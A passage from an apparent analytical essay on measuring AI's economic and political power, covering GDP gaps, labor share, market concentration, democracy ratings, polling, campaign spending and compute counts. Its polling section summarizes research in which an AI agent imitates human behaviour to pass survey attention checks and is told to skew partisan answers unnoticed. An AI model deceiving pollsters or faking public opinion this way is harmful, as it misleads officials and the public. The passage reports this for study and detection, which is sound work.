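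SemiAnalysis expects a larger gap from work that nobody paid for before. Its example is a literature review that used to cost $2,000 and now costs $2, so people order one before every project. Valuing those extra reviews at $2,000 each would overstate their worth, since the buyers had declined them at that price. If a company orders ten and would have paid $50 for each, it gets $500 of value for $20. GDP may miss most of that $500, but valuing the reviews at the old price would give $20,000.

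### How much output is missing?

SemiAnalysis also estimates that tasks current AI could credibly take over or assist with account for $1.5 trillion in labor costs. The firm says this figure is not an estimate of missing output. Most of the evidence it has collected shows AI helping workers rather than replacing them.

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) try to measure AI output more directly. They estimate that American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or about 2.4-fold a year. Over the same period, the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell by about 94 percent a year, so each dollar bought roughly 16 times as much as a year earlier. Together, these changes made the quality-adjusted output of running models grow about 39-fold a year.

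Almost none of this growth appears in GDP, partly because businesses buy much of the output as an input to their own products. If all the quality gains had passed into final goods, they would have added 2 percentage points to real GDP in 2024 and 4 in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey treat these figures as an upper bound. Their quality adjustment relies on test scores, and a model that answers 16 times as many test questions per dollar is not necessarily worth 16 times as much to a hospital. They also assumed that companies split their computing about equally between running models and developing them, because hardly any data on the split exist.

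Economists have searched for missing output before. Korinek and McKelvey cite a 1999 study by Jerry Hausman, which found that the official US price index for telephone services overstated inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because it left out mobile phones. Later researchers asked whether free internet services could explain two decades of disappointing productivity growth. They concluded that the missing value was real but too small to explain the slowdown, and that it did not match the differences in slowdown between countries. Korinek and McKelvey accept that conclusion and do not claim that AI already distorts headline GDP much. They expect AI to differ from earlier technologies later because it may replace labor. Earlier technologies still needed people to use them, which limited how much output the statistics could miss.

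In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate how much AI investment had raised GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Building data centers had raised it by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small because companies import most of the equipment, and imports do not count as American output. Furman sees only "debatable and not large" signs of higher productivity from AI and leaves them out of the calculation. The estimate therefore covers spending by companies and shareholders because of AI, and does not test whether AI is doing a lot of work that the statistics miss.

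Productivity figures cannot settle that either. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a productivity measure that removes the effect of using existing workers and machines more intensively. That measure grew by 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while ordinary labor productivity grew by about 2.5 percent. The gap is a good reason to doubt that AI caused the recorded boom. But the measure is calculated from recorded output, so it also leaves out any work missing from GDP.

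The best-documented gap comes instead from chips that are designed in the United States but made and sold abroad. *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, gives the example of a chip that Nvidia designs in the United States and foreign contractors make for $10,000. Nvidia sells it abroad to a server maker for $40,000, and an American data center buys it inside a server for $50,000. To calculate GDP, statisticians add the $50,000 of investment and subtract $50,000 of imports. They should also add $30,000 of exports for Nvidia's contribution, but they don't record these exports because the chip never leaves an American port.

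Epoch AI estimates that this omission had lowered measured American growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the previous year, as much as Furman's whole estimate for the data centers. Nvidia's profits do appear in gross domestic income (GDI), which adds up incomes instead of spending. The missing value therefore comes from a closely watched company, not from unseen work by AI. Economists have a plausible explanation for how AI's work could go unmeasured and an upper bound on the amount, but no evidence yet of a large gap.

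### Who receives the income

The bakery's contract left GDP unchanged but moved $1,000 away from a worker. The labor share is supposed to measure such shifts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the US labor share at 52.7 percent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a lower Commerce Department figure, which is employees' pay and benefits divided by GDI. On that measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income.

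Pay can rise while the labor share falls. If an hour's work produces $110 of goods instead of $100 and hourly pay rises from $60 to $63, the labor share falls from 60 to 57 percent. Something similar happened in the year to the third quarter of 2026, when hourly pay rose by 0.7 percent after inflation and productivity rose by 2.4 percent.

The same fall can also have very different causes, as an invented firm illustrates:

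| What happens | Value of an hour's output | Pay | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 | $60 | 60% |
| Software takes over some tasks | $100 | $50 | 50% |
| Workers lose bargaining power | $100 | $50 | 50% |
| The firm gains power over its customers | $120 | $60 | 50% |

Automation and weaker bargaining can lower the labor share by the same amount, so a fall in the share doesn't show which one caused it. The share can also fall without any firm changing the fraction of its value that it pays in wages. Suppose one company pays out 70 percent of the value it creates as wages and another of the same size pays out 40 percent. The overall labor share is 55 percent. If the second company grows to three-quarters of the market, the overall share drops to 47.5 percent. Economists call this the "superstar firm" explanation. Akimitsu (2026), a study of concentration in the AI supply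 chain in *Artificial Intelligence*, also cites research by Simcha Barkai, who found that pure profits rose while the shares of both labor and capital fell. Capital's share here means the normal return on machines and buildings. If automation alone had caused the fall in labor's share, capital's share should have risen.

The labor share's record low is a poor measure of AI's effect, mainly because at least two-thirds of the fall came before ChatGPT existed. The share peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (Axios, 2026) lists the decline of private-sector unions, globalization and earlier automation, such as robots in car factories, as likely causes.

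The fall in the labor share since the pandemic is harder to explain. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog, Liberty Street Economics, found that it resembled earlier falls, both in how it moved with the business cycle and in how much came from shifts between parts of the economy. *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (Garga and Olivei, 2026) compared industries and found some role for technology but little evidence that market power had risen independently. Garga and Olivei add that new technology may have given firms more market power, which would make the two explanations hard to separate.

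Technology in such studies covers more than AI. S&P Global (2026) calls AI a leading contributor to the decline in the labor share since the pandemic. But Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find only small and mixed effects on the labor market so far, and think the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. AI may well be adding to the latest decline, particularly through the profits of companies that supply data centers, but the labor share cannot show how much.

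AI could also distort the measurement of labor's share of income. Garga and Olivei mention the treatment of depreciation, the loss of value as equipment wears out and ages, among the difficulties in calculating that share. Data centers make this more important because their chips lose value quickly. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which $52 goes to workers and $20 replaces worn-out equipment. Workers receive 52 percent of total output and 65 percent of what remains after depreciation. If output then rises by $2 and all of it goes to replace obsolete chips, workers' share of total output falls to 51 percent, while their share after depreciation stays at 65 percent. The usual measure, the share of total output, would show a shift from labor to capital even though the owners were no richer.

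Average wages can mislead in the opposite direction because, as SemiAnalysis points out, they may rise when AI displaces junior staff. An office with three juniors on $50,000 each and a partner on $150,000 pays $75,000 on average. If it dismisses two juniors, the average rises to $100,000, though nobody got a raise and the remaining junior's bargaining position has probably worsened.

Another problem with wealth shares is that they depend on what investors expect. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared, and that the value of those seven has more than tripled. Suppose the richest tenth of a population owns $60 of every $100 of wealth, including $20 in AI stocks, while everyone else owns $40, including $2 in AI stocks. If those stocks triple in value, the richest tenth owns $100 out of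 $144, or 69 percent. If the stocks fall back, so does that percentage. While the wealth lasts, its owners can borrow against it or donate it to a campaign. But a rise in their share of wealth may reflect a forecast of future profits rather than any present ability to influence people.

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described two possible outcomes in a November speech (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). Competition could turn AI into a cheap commodity whose gains spread widely, as happened with the internet, or the gains could go to the owners of a few winning companies. The outcome depends on how far AI companies will be able to set their own terms.

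### Markups and the economics of scale

The standard sign that a company can set terms is a price well above its cost:

markup = (price − marginal cost) ÷ marginal cost

A company with many equal competitors cannot keep its price far above marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, because a rival would undercut it. Akimitsu cites an estimate by Jan De Loecker and colleagues that the average American markup over marginal cost rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent.

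For AI models, a high markup is weaker evidence of power because the formula ignores the cost of developing the product. Korinek and McKelvey assume that revenue from AI services is 1.5 times what companies spend on the computing to run them. On that assumption, American AI services brought in $164 billion of revenue in 2025 and used $110 billion of computing to run, a markup of 50 percent. The remaining $55 billion would have covered only half of the $110 billion of computing used to develop models. An industry can therefore have high markups and still lose money. Markups can also understate power, since a company that offers a free service has no positive markup but may be acquiring users who will find it hard to leave.

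The same cost structure is the basis of a widely cited argument that the market will become concentrated. As Akimitsu summarizes their 2025 paper, Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue that economies of scale and scope in computing, data and talent push the market for foundation models (large models that many products build on) toward a few firms. Economies of scale mean that the cost per unit falls as output grows. If F is the fixed cost of developing a model, q the number of units sold and c the cost of each extra unit, then:

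average cost = F ÷ q + c

Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion on a model, and each unit of use then costs $1 to supply. The larger developer sells a billion units, so its average cost is $2 per unit. The smaller one sells 100 million, so its average cost is $11. At a price of $3, the larger developer makes $1 billion and the smaller one loses $800 million. Economies of scope strengthen the effect. A single model can write contracts, computer code and lesson plans, so its owner can spread the same fixed cost over several markets.

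This argument depends on whether customers insist on the newest models. Korinek and McKelvey use an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. After two years, a newcomer could match the $1 billion model for about $111 million. By then the leaders would have better models, so customers who needed the best would still have few suppliers, while those with easier tasks could choose among many. Akimitsu's HHI for model use is near 1,150, well below the 1,800 at which American authorities call a market highly concentrated, so the pressure toward concentration that Korinek and Vipra identified has not yet produced a highly concentrated market.

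### Why concentration is not the same as market power

Even an HHI of 5,000 would not prove that the leading company could dictate terms. Steven Berry, Chad Syverson and Carl Shapiro made this point in separate 2019 articles about the whole economy, which Akimitsu summarizes. Berry and two coauthors warn against the old habit of inferring market power directly from the number and size of firms in an industry. Syverson notes that conclusions depend on how researchers define and measure market power, and that calculating markups from company accounts requires strong assumptions.

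Shapiro argues that a rise in concentration should be judged by its cause. Suppose four AI developers each have 25 percent of a market, and one of them halves its costs and then its price. Its share rises to 70 percent, and the others fall to 10 percent each. The HHI rises from 2,500 to 5,200, but customers are better off. A merger that produced the same shares and let the leader double its price would give the same HHI.

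National concentration can also rise while customers gain choices. Suppose ten towns of equal size each have a single accountant. Each firm has 10 percent of the national market, so the national HHI is 1,000, but the HHI in every town is 10,000. If an AI accounting service then takes half of the business in every town, every customer gains an alternative and the local HHI falls to 5,000, but the national HHI rises to 2,750. Akimitsu cites evidence that concentration in American product markets rose nationally and fell locally between 1990 and 2014.

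Even if the objection holds, concentration could still be harmful. The accounting service might use its early profits to drive out the local accountants and then raise its prices. To find out whether it has power, an investigator has to ask what customers would do if it raised prices by, say, 10 percent. A 70 percent share gives it little power if most would leave, but even a 20 percent share might give it a lot if they could not move their records elsewhere. Akimitsu holds that the HHI is informative when researchers draw the market's boundary where substitution becomes difficult, which is easier for a specific component than for a service with many uses.

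### When a supplier owns part of its customer

Market shares are also calculated as if companies were separate, and in AI many are not. Developers get much of their computing from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, as Carollo and colleagues note, and several cloud companies have invested in the developers they supply. In January 2025, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, a competition authority, published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received shares in the developers, rights to part of their revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to limit the developers' dealings with others. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partners' cloud services.

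A cloud company can raise its market share without any new outside customer by investing in a developer that spends the money on the company's cloud. Suppose the company sells $30 billion of a $100 billion market and invests $10 billion in such a developer. When the developer spends that money, it returns to the company as revenue. The company's sales rise to $40 billion in a market of $110 billion, and its share rises from 30 to about 36 percent.

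In the market for models, the error goes the other way, and the HHI understates concentration. If one cloud company has a large stake in two of four equal developers and can influence both, counting the two as one firm would make some sense, and would raise the HHI from 2,500 to 3,750. The appropriate figure lies between these, depending on how much influence the stakes bring under contracts that are mostly confidential. The Commission's staff also worried about effects that market shares would not capture. A partnership could make it costly for a developer to change suppliers, leave other developers short of computing, or give the cloud company sensitive technical and business information.

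Later deals have complicated the connections between AI developers and cloud companies. In November 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years, although Microsoft was its largest outside investor. In the same month, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. A developer with a second supplier can threaten to move its work, so each cloud company probably has less power over it than before. But Microsoft now has a financial interest in two rival developers, and less reason to want either to undercut the other. Cloud and model market shares would reflect the purchases but no other part of these agreements.

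## Political influence within a country: votes, opinion, money and institutions

Public records cover domestic politics better than they cover contracts between AI companies. Officials count votes and seats, pollsters publish what people say they want, and disclosure laws require campaign groups and lobbyists to report some of their spending. Researchers ask experts to rate things that have no official count, such as the independence of courts. Each of these measures is a proxy for a different part of political power, and AI affects some of them much more than others.

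Votes are the hardest measure for AI to distort, because election officials check voters against a register of real people. They can also come close to measuring power directly. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the 2026 US midterm elections. Where such a vote is binding, it stops a company from building a data center it would otherwise have built, which is what Dahl meant by power. In the longer term, even an accurate count might no longer measure voters' power, for instance if rulers came to need fewer soldiers and officials and could ignore voters.

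### How experts rate democracy

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, publishes some of the most detailed ratings of political institutions. It asks several experts on each country, usually about five, the same questions about each year, such as whether the government harasses journalists. The experts typically answer on a scale from 0 to 4.

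One expert's 2 may be another's 3, so V-Dem does not simply average the answers. Its statistical model assumes that a country has a true level z, which each expert perceives with some error, and that each expert has personal thresholds for moving from one answer to the next:

P(expert r answers k) = Φ(t(r,k+1) − b(r)·z) − Φ(t(r,k) − b(r)·z)

Here t(r,k) is the threshold at which expert r starts to answer k, b(r) is the expert's reliability, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose z is 0.5 and both experts have a reliability of 1. A strict expert whose threshold for answering 3 is 1.0 has a 31 percent chance of answering 3 or higher, while a lenient expert whose threshold is 0 has a 69 percent chance. Their answers will often differ even though they are rating the same country. To estimate the thresholds, V-Dem asks experts to rate descriptions of invented countries and asks some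 of them to rate several real ones.

V-Dem then combines the results into indices. Its Electoral Democracy Index uses five components, including clean elections and freedom of expression, and takes the midpoint between their product and their weighted average. It includes the product because freedom of expression does not make up for unfair elections. If clean elections, which has a weight of one quarter, scores 0.4 and the other four components score 1, the weighted average is 0.85 and the product is 0.40, so the index is about 0.63.

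This method corrects well for disagreement among experts, but less well for a shift they all share. If every expert became gloomier in the same year, the model would record a decline in democracy. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, suspected such a shift and looked instead at facts that seem to need less judgment, such as how often incumbents lose elections. They found little evidence that democracy had declined worldwide over the previous decade. V-Dem's researchers replied that their own tests showed no such pessimism, and that "objective" indicators also depend on hidden judgments. For example, someone counting changes of government has to decide whether to include a president's handover to a chosen successor.

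*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* tried to connect the two approaches by estimating the expert scores that observable facts would predict. It found no change in the average level of democracy, or at most a modest decline, and identified the ratings of Freedom House, an American organization, as inconsistent with the facts. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng accept that both explanations may be partly true: experts may have changed their standards, and objective measures may miss important parts of the decline. They also note that the trend looks different if researchers weight countries by population. Part of the disagreement is about how to define democracy, since Little and Meng start from what *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* calls a "quasi-minimalist" idea of it, centered on elections that can remove a government. The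 global average can also stay flat while democracy declines steeply in a few countries.

AI makes it harder to choose between objective measures and expert judgments. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) warns that objective measures can miss aspects of erosion that are hard to measure. A government that used AI to read its opponents' messages could still hold elections on schedule, so experts would have to notice the surveillance. But experts may also come to rely on AI. If five experts make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average is about 0.45. If they all consult the same chatbot and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it rises to 0.77. Their agreement would also raise the reliability that V-Dem's model estimates for them. This is speculative, though V-Dem could check by asking experts what they consulted.

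### AI that answers polls

Many polls recruit people from online panels that almost anyone can join in return for small payments. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent to test whether the usual checks on such panels would stop it. One layer of the agent reads the survey page and enters the answers, imitating human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The other layer, OpenAI's language model o4-mini, receives an invented person's age, race, education, income, state and party, and a record of its earlier answers. Westwood instructed the model to give plausible human answers in a prompt of about 500 words, which included no guidance on particular questions.

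Westwood gave an AI agent 20 attention checks, questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots, 300 times each. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 percent. One question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. It also declined 97.7 percent of tasks that are easy for AI but that most people can't do, such as quoting the Constitution exactly.

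Westwood then added a sentence telling the agent to favor one party. The Republican share of answers to a question about the 2028 presidential election rose from 38.3 percent to 97.3 percent with a pro-Republican instruction and fell to 1 percent with a pro-Democratic one. The invented respondents' stated party membership hardly changed, so a pollster who checked the balance of Democrats and Republicans would not have noticed the manipulation.

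In a close race, a manipulator would need very few fake respondents to change which candidate leads a poll. Westwood took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated that adding between 10 and 52 fake ones would have reversed which candidate was ahead. A lead of one percentage point in a poll of that size is about 16 people, so 17 fake supporters of the other candidate would reverse it.

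An AI agent that answers questions well must still get into a poll to affect it. To save time, Westwood generated the answers without running them through the layer that imitates human behavior. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that he never showed an agent maintaining an account on a real panel, where the company tracks devices and behavior over many surveys. One of these researchers works for Prolific, a survey company, and another used to advise it, but their description of what the experiment tested is fair. Westwood himself says that a manipulator would have to obtain accounts and be sampled, and that polls drawing people from lists of addresses or random telephone numbers are probably immune.

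*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) examines how common AI respondents are in practice. The researchers tried 12 detection tests on 211 people whom they watched in person and on a range of AI agents, then kept the five that worked. The best test was based on typing rhythm and pasting. Among the verified people, 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five tests. On online platforms, the share ranged from 6 percent at Prolific to 41 percent at Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which stopped taking new customers at the end of July 2026.

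A study funded by Prolific flagged far fewer responses: under 1 percent of about 4,800 from 12 companies, and 16 percent of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Both studies found that Mechanical Turk was by far the worst. Westwood points out that Prolific has a financial stake and that outsiders cannot test its detection tool. The samples also differed, since the Prolific study used only participants with high approval ratings. Neither study's percentages count AI agents alone, because people who paste in text can also fail the tests. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an international trade in survey fraud, in which apparent bots were often people abroad with poor English.

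Zhang and colleagues also ran agents on an extended version of Westwood's prompt, and their tests caught every agent that worked without human help. They missed only one agent, whose designer knew the tests in advance. That agent took 22.5 minutes and $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could make a living that way. The loss may discourage people who fill in surveys for money, who deploy most agents at present according to *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026). It is less likely to discourage a campaign that wants to move a poll, because running that agent 52 times would cost about $324. The campaign would probably find it harder to get 52 accounts into the right sample than to pay for the agent.

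Accurate polling is therefore still possible, but it costs more. *Public opinion trends in American society* notes that AI respondents are virtually absent from two long-running academic surveys that interview people face to face. The main risk is in cheap online polls on subjects such as AI licensing, where a legislator may see only one poll and have no others to compare it with.

### Apparent support and real persuasion

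Fake respondents mislead pollsters about public opinion without changing it. Whoever faked the poll can still gain power over a minister if, for example, she drops a licensing bill because the poll convinced her that voters hate it.

Language models can also fake public support in comments to government agencies and letters to politicians. American agencies invite public comments on many proposals. For *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019), Max Weiss used a language model to write 1,001 comments about a health insurance proposal from Idaho. These comments made up more than half of all those the government received, until Weiss withdrew them. People who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. For *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps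 and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by students and some by the language model GPT-3. The legislators' response rates to the two kinds differed by less than two percentage points.

Both studies were experiments, and there is less evidence about real campaigns. *Anatomy of an AI-Powered Malicious Social Botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to post text from ChatGPT. Yang and Menczer found the network because some accounts had accidentally posted the chatbot's standard refusals. They would have missed a more careful operator, so nobody can estimate the total number of such accounts from discoveries like this one.

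In December 2021, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* tested how well articles from real propaganda campaigns and GPT-3 articles on the same topics persuaded 8,221 American adults. About 24 percent of people agreed with the propagandists' claims without reading an article, 44 percent after reading a GPT-3 article and 47 percent after reading an original. These effects are large, but the topics were mostly foreign affairs, on which few readers had firm views.

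In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved about 1.5 points toward him. These shifts are larger than television advertisements usually produce. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effects were around 10 points. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

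Such experiments measure the effect on people who agreed to take part. The effect on an electorate also depends on how many people the persuader reaches. If 2 percent of voters had a conversation that moved them by 4 points, the average across all voters would shift by only 0.08 points, whereas seventeen fake respondents could change a poll's result by about a point. For now, it looks much easier to fake a shift in opinion than to cause one, except perhaps for a company whose chatbot millions already consult.

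### What the 2026 midterm spending shows

American campaigns have to report much of what they spend. In the 2026 midterms, they spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The ratio implies that the 2024 total was only about $60,000. A sum that small probably leaves out many ads that nobody recognized as AI-made, so the growth rate is unreliable.

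Recognizing these ads is the main difficulty. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counts an ad if it carries an AI disclaimer, if news media or an ad-tracking firm report that it used AI, or if project staff spot and confirm it. The count rose from 33 ads with about $20 million in spending in May to 164 ads with almost $80 million by early September. Ads without a disclaimer accounted for 78 percent of that spending, and no federal rule requires one. The project calls its total an undercount. The total rises when campaigns use more AI, but also when researchers find AI ads they had missed.

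Even a complete count of spending on political ads with AI-made content would mostly measure what campaigns pay for airtime. It would include all $5 million that a campaign paid to broadcast an ad with one AI-made background, but it would leave out a campaign's use of a chatbot to write a different email to every voter in a district.

The AI industry's own election spending is easier to trace. It goes mainly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its rival, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic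 and wants stronger safeguards.

The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and he lost even though Public First spent about $15 million for him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future may have changed who holds the seat but not how that person votes on AI. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Bores thinks the spending drew attention to the issue.

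After the primaries, the networks became cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. Like Dahl's chameleon, a donor who backs likely winners can look influential without changing the result, although the money may still earn the winners' gratitude, which election results would not show. The network did take a risk in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". The money may have hurt her, which would be an example of Dahl's negative power, but a single race is not enough to establish that.

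The totals also leave out a lot. Stan's figure covers only Congress, but *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth 2026) describes similar spending on state races. The totals exclude the millions of dollars that Anthropic gave to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that it not use the money for elections. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that one watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. The totals wouldn't show a nondecision either, such as a state legislator giving up on an AI bill after seeing $8.1 million spent on defeating Bores.

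### A draft bill that no spending figure records

American lobbyists have to report what they spend and which issues they work on, but not the texts they hand to lawmakers. A confidential draft law on AI safety that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress became public only through a leak, when Politico published it in October 2026.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026). Independent evaluators would test the models, and developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*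 that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress, and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic defended the proposals as sensible and said they matched a framework it had promoted openly since June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise the draft after the criticism.

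Anthropic's draft legislation is evidence that the company has access to Congress, but not yet that it has power over what Congress passes. It is also unclear who influenced whom. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone beyond its task, and that he had not read the result. If lawmakers did ask for the text, the company's influence came partly from its ability to write something they could not easily write themselves.

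A researcher could look for the draft's wording in later bills. But the draft's definition of dangerous risks resembles the one in California's AI laws, so a match on that definition might only mean that the draft and the later bill both copied California's.

### Language models as coders of political texts

Language models contaminate polls, but they can also improve other measures of power by cheaply doing work that is tedious for people, such as searching thousands of bills for borrowed wording. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) tested how well ChatGPT could classify 6,183 tweets and news articles by features such as topic and stance. Judged against trained research assistants, ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than Mechanical Turk workers. Each label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of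 what the workers cost. At that price, a researcher could classify two million parliamentary speeches for $6,000.

Language models could also help with the dispute over democratic decline. The same expert may apply harsher standards in 2026 than in 2006, but a researcher can use one fixed model to rate both years from news reports. If the model underrates democracy by the same amount in both years, the error does not affect the trend. The errors would differ if the press had become less free in between, because the later reports would be censored.

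Labeling errors that look small can greatly distort estimates of political opinion. Suppose 10 percent of speeches oppose AI licensing, and a model correctly labels 90 percent of the speeches on each side. The opposing speeches it finds make up 9 percent of the total, but it also mislabels 10 percent of the other speeches as opposed, which adds another 9 percent. The researcher reports 18 percent opposition, almost twice the true figure.

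*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann et al., 2025) measured how often such errors lead to wrong conclusions. It used 18 models to repeat 37 labeling tasks from 21 published studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the best models led to the wrong conclusion about a third of the time, and labels from small models about half the time. Newer models probably do better, but a researcher can still try several models and prompts and report whichever gives the answer they prefer.

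Some of the errors are politically biased. *LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025) found that changing the party name attached to a political statement affected whether a model called the statement positive or negative. Human coders had shown this bias only with extreme parties, but some models also showed it with center-left and center-right parties. In the licensing example, if the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of one party's speeches and 5 percent of another's, it would report 18 percent opposition in the first party and 13.5 percent in the second, even though the two parties were equally opposed.

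Researchers can correct for this if people also label a random sample of the speeches. The sample gives the model's hit rate and its false alarm rate, and the true share follows:

true share = (measured share − false alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false alarm rate)

For the first party this is (0.18 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 10 percent. For the second it is (0.135 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), which is also 10 percent. The correction works only if the researchers estimate the error rates separately for each party, so they need enough hand-labeled speeches from both.

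## Who owns, uses and controls computing power

*Compute*, the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models, comes from physical objects, so it is easier to measure than polls, speeches and expert ratings, which researchers have to interpret first. A few companies design nearly all of the world's AI chips, and most of them report their sales to investors. Large installations are also hard to hide because the chips need so much electricity. Worldwide, they draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Akimitsu cites a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry and colleagues, who call compute detectable, quantifiable and excludable. Excludable means that someone can deny it to others, which is easier with chips than with data because data can be copied.

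Counting chips does not show who has power over them. Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI company formerly called xAI that merged into Elon Musk's SpaceX. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. SpaceXAI therefore owns the chips, Anthropic decides what they compute, and both companies are subject to American law. Because ownership, use and legal authority are separate, a statistic that measures one well can measure another very badly. None of the three alone determines how capable a model is, since that also depends on software.

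### How to count chips without a register

No public register lists the world's AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates their number from company accounts. For Nvidia, which sells most of them, Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue from AI computing hardware among chip models, using the company's comments to investors, and divides each model's share by its estimated price.

Estimates of how many chips Nvidia has sold depend heavily on the assumed price per chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates from the quarterly accounts that the revenue was closer to $126 billion, which would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. Its model estimates 4.3 million, close to Huang's figure. For the newer Blackwell generation, the model estimates about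 2.5 million, some 15 percent fewer than Huang's 3 million. An error of that size is tolerable when the total can triple in a year.

There is less evidence about other chipmakers. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and kept them all until 2026, so they had no market price. To estimate the number of TPUs, Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom, which supplies the chips, and divides that by a price calculated from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. It relies on outside analysts for Huawei's chips.

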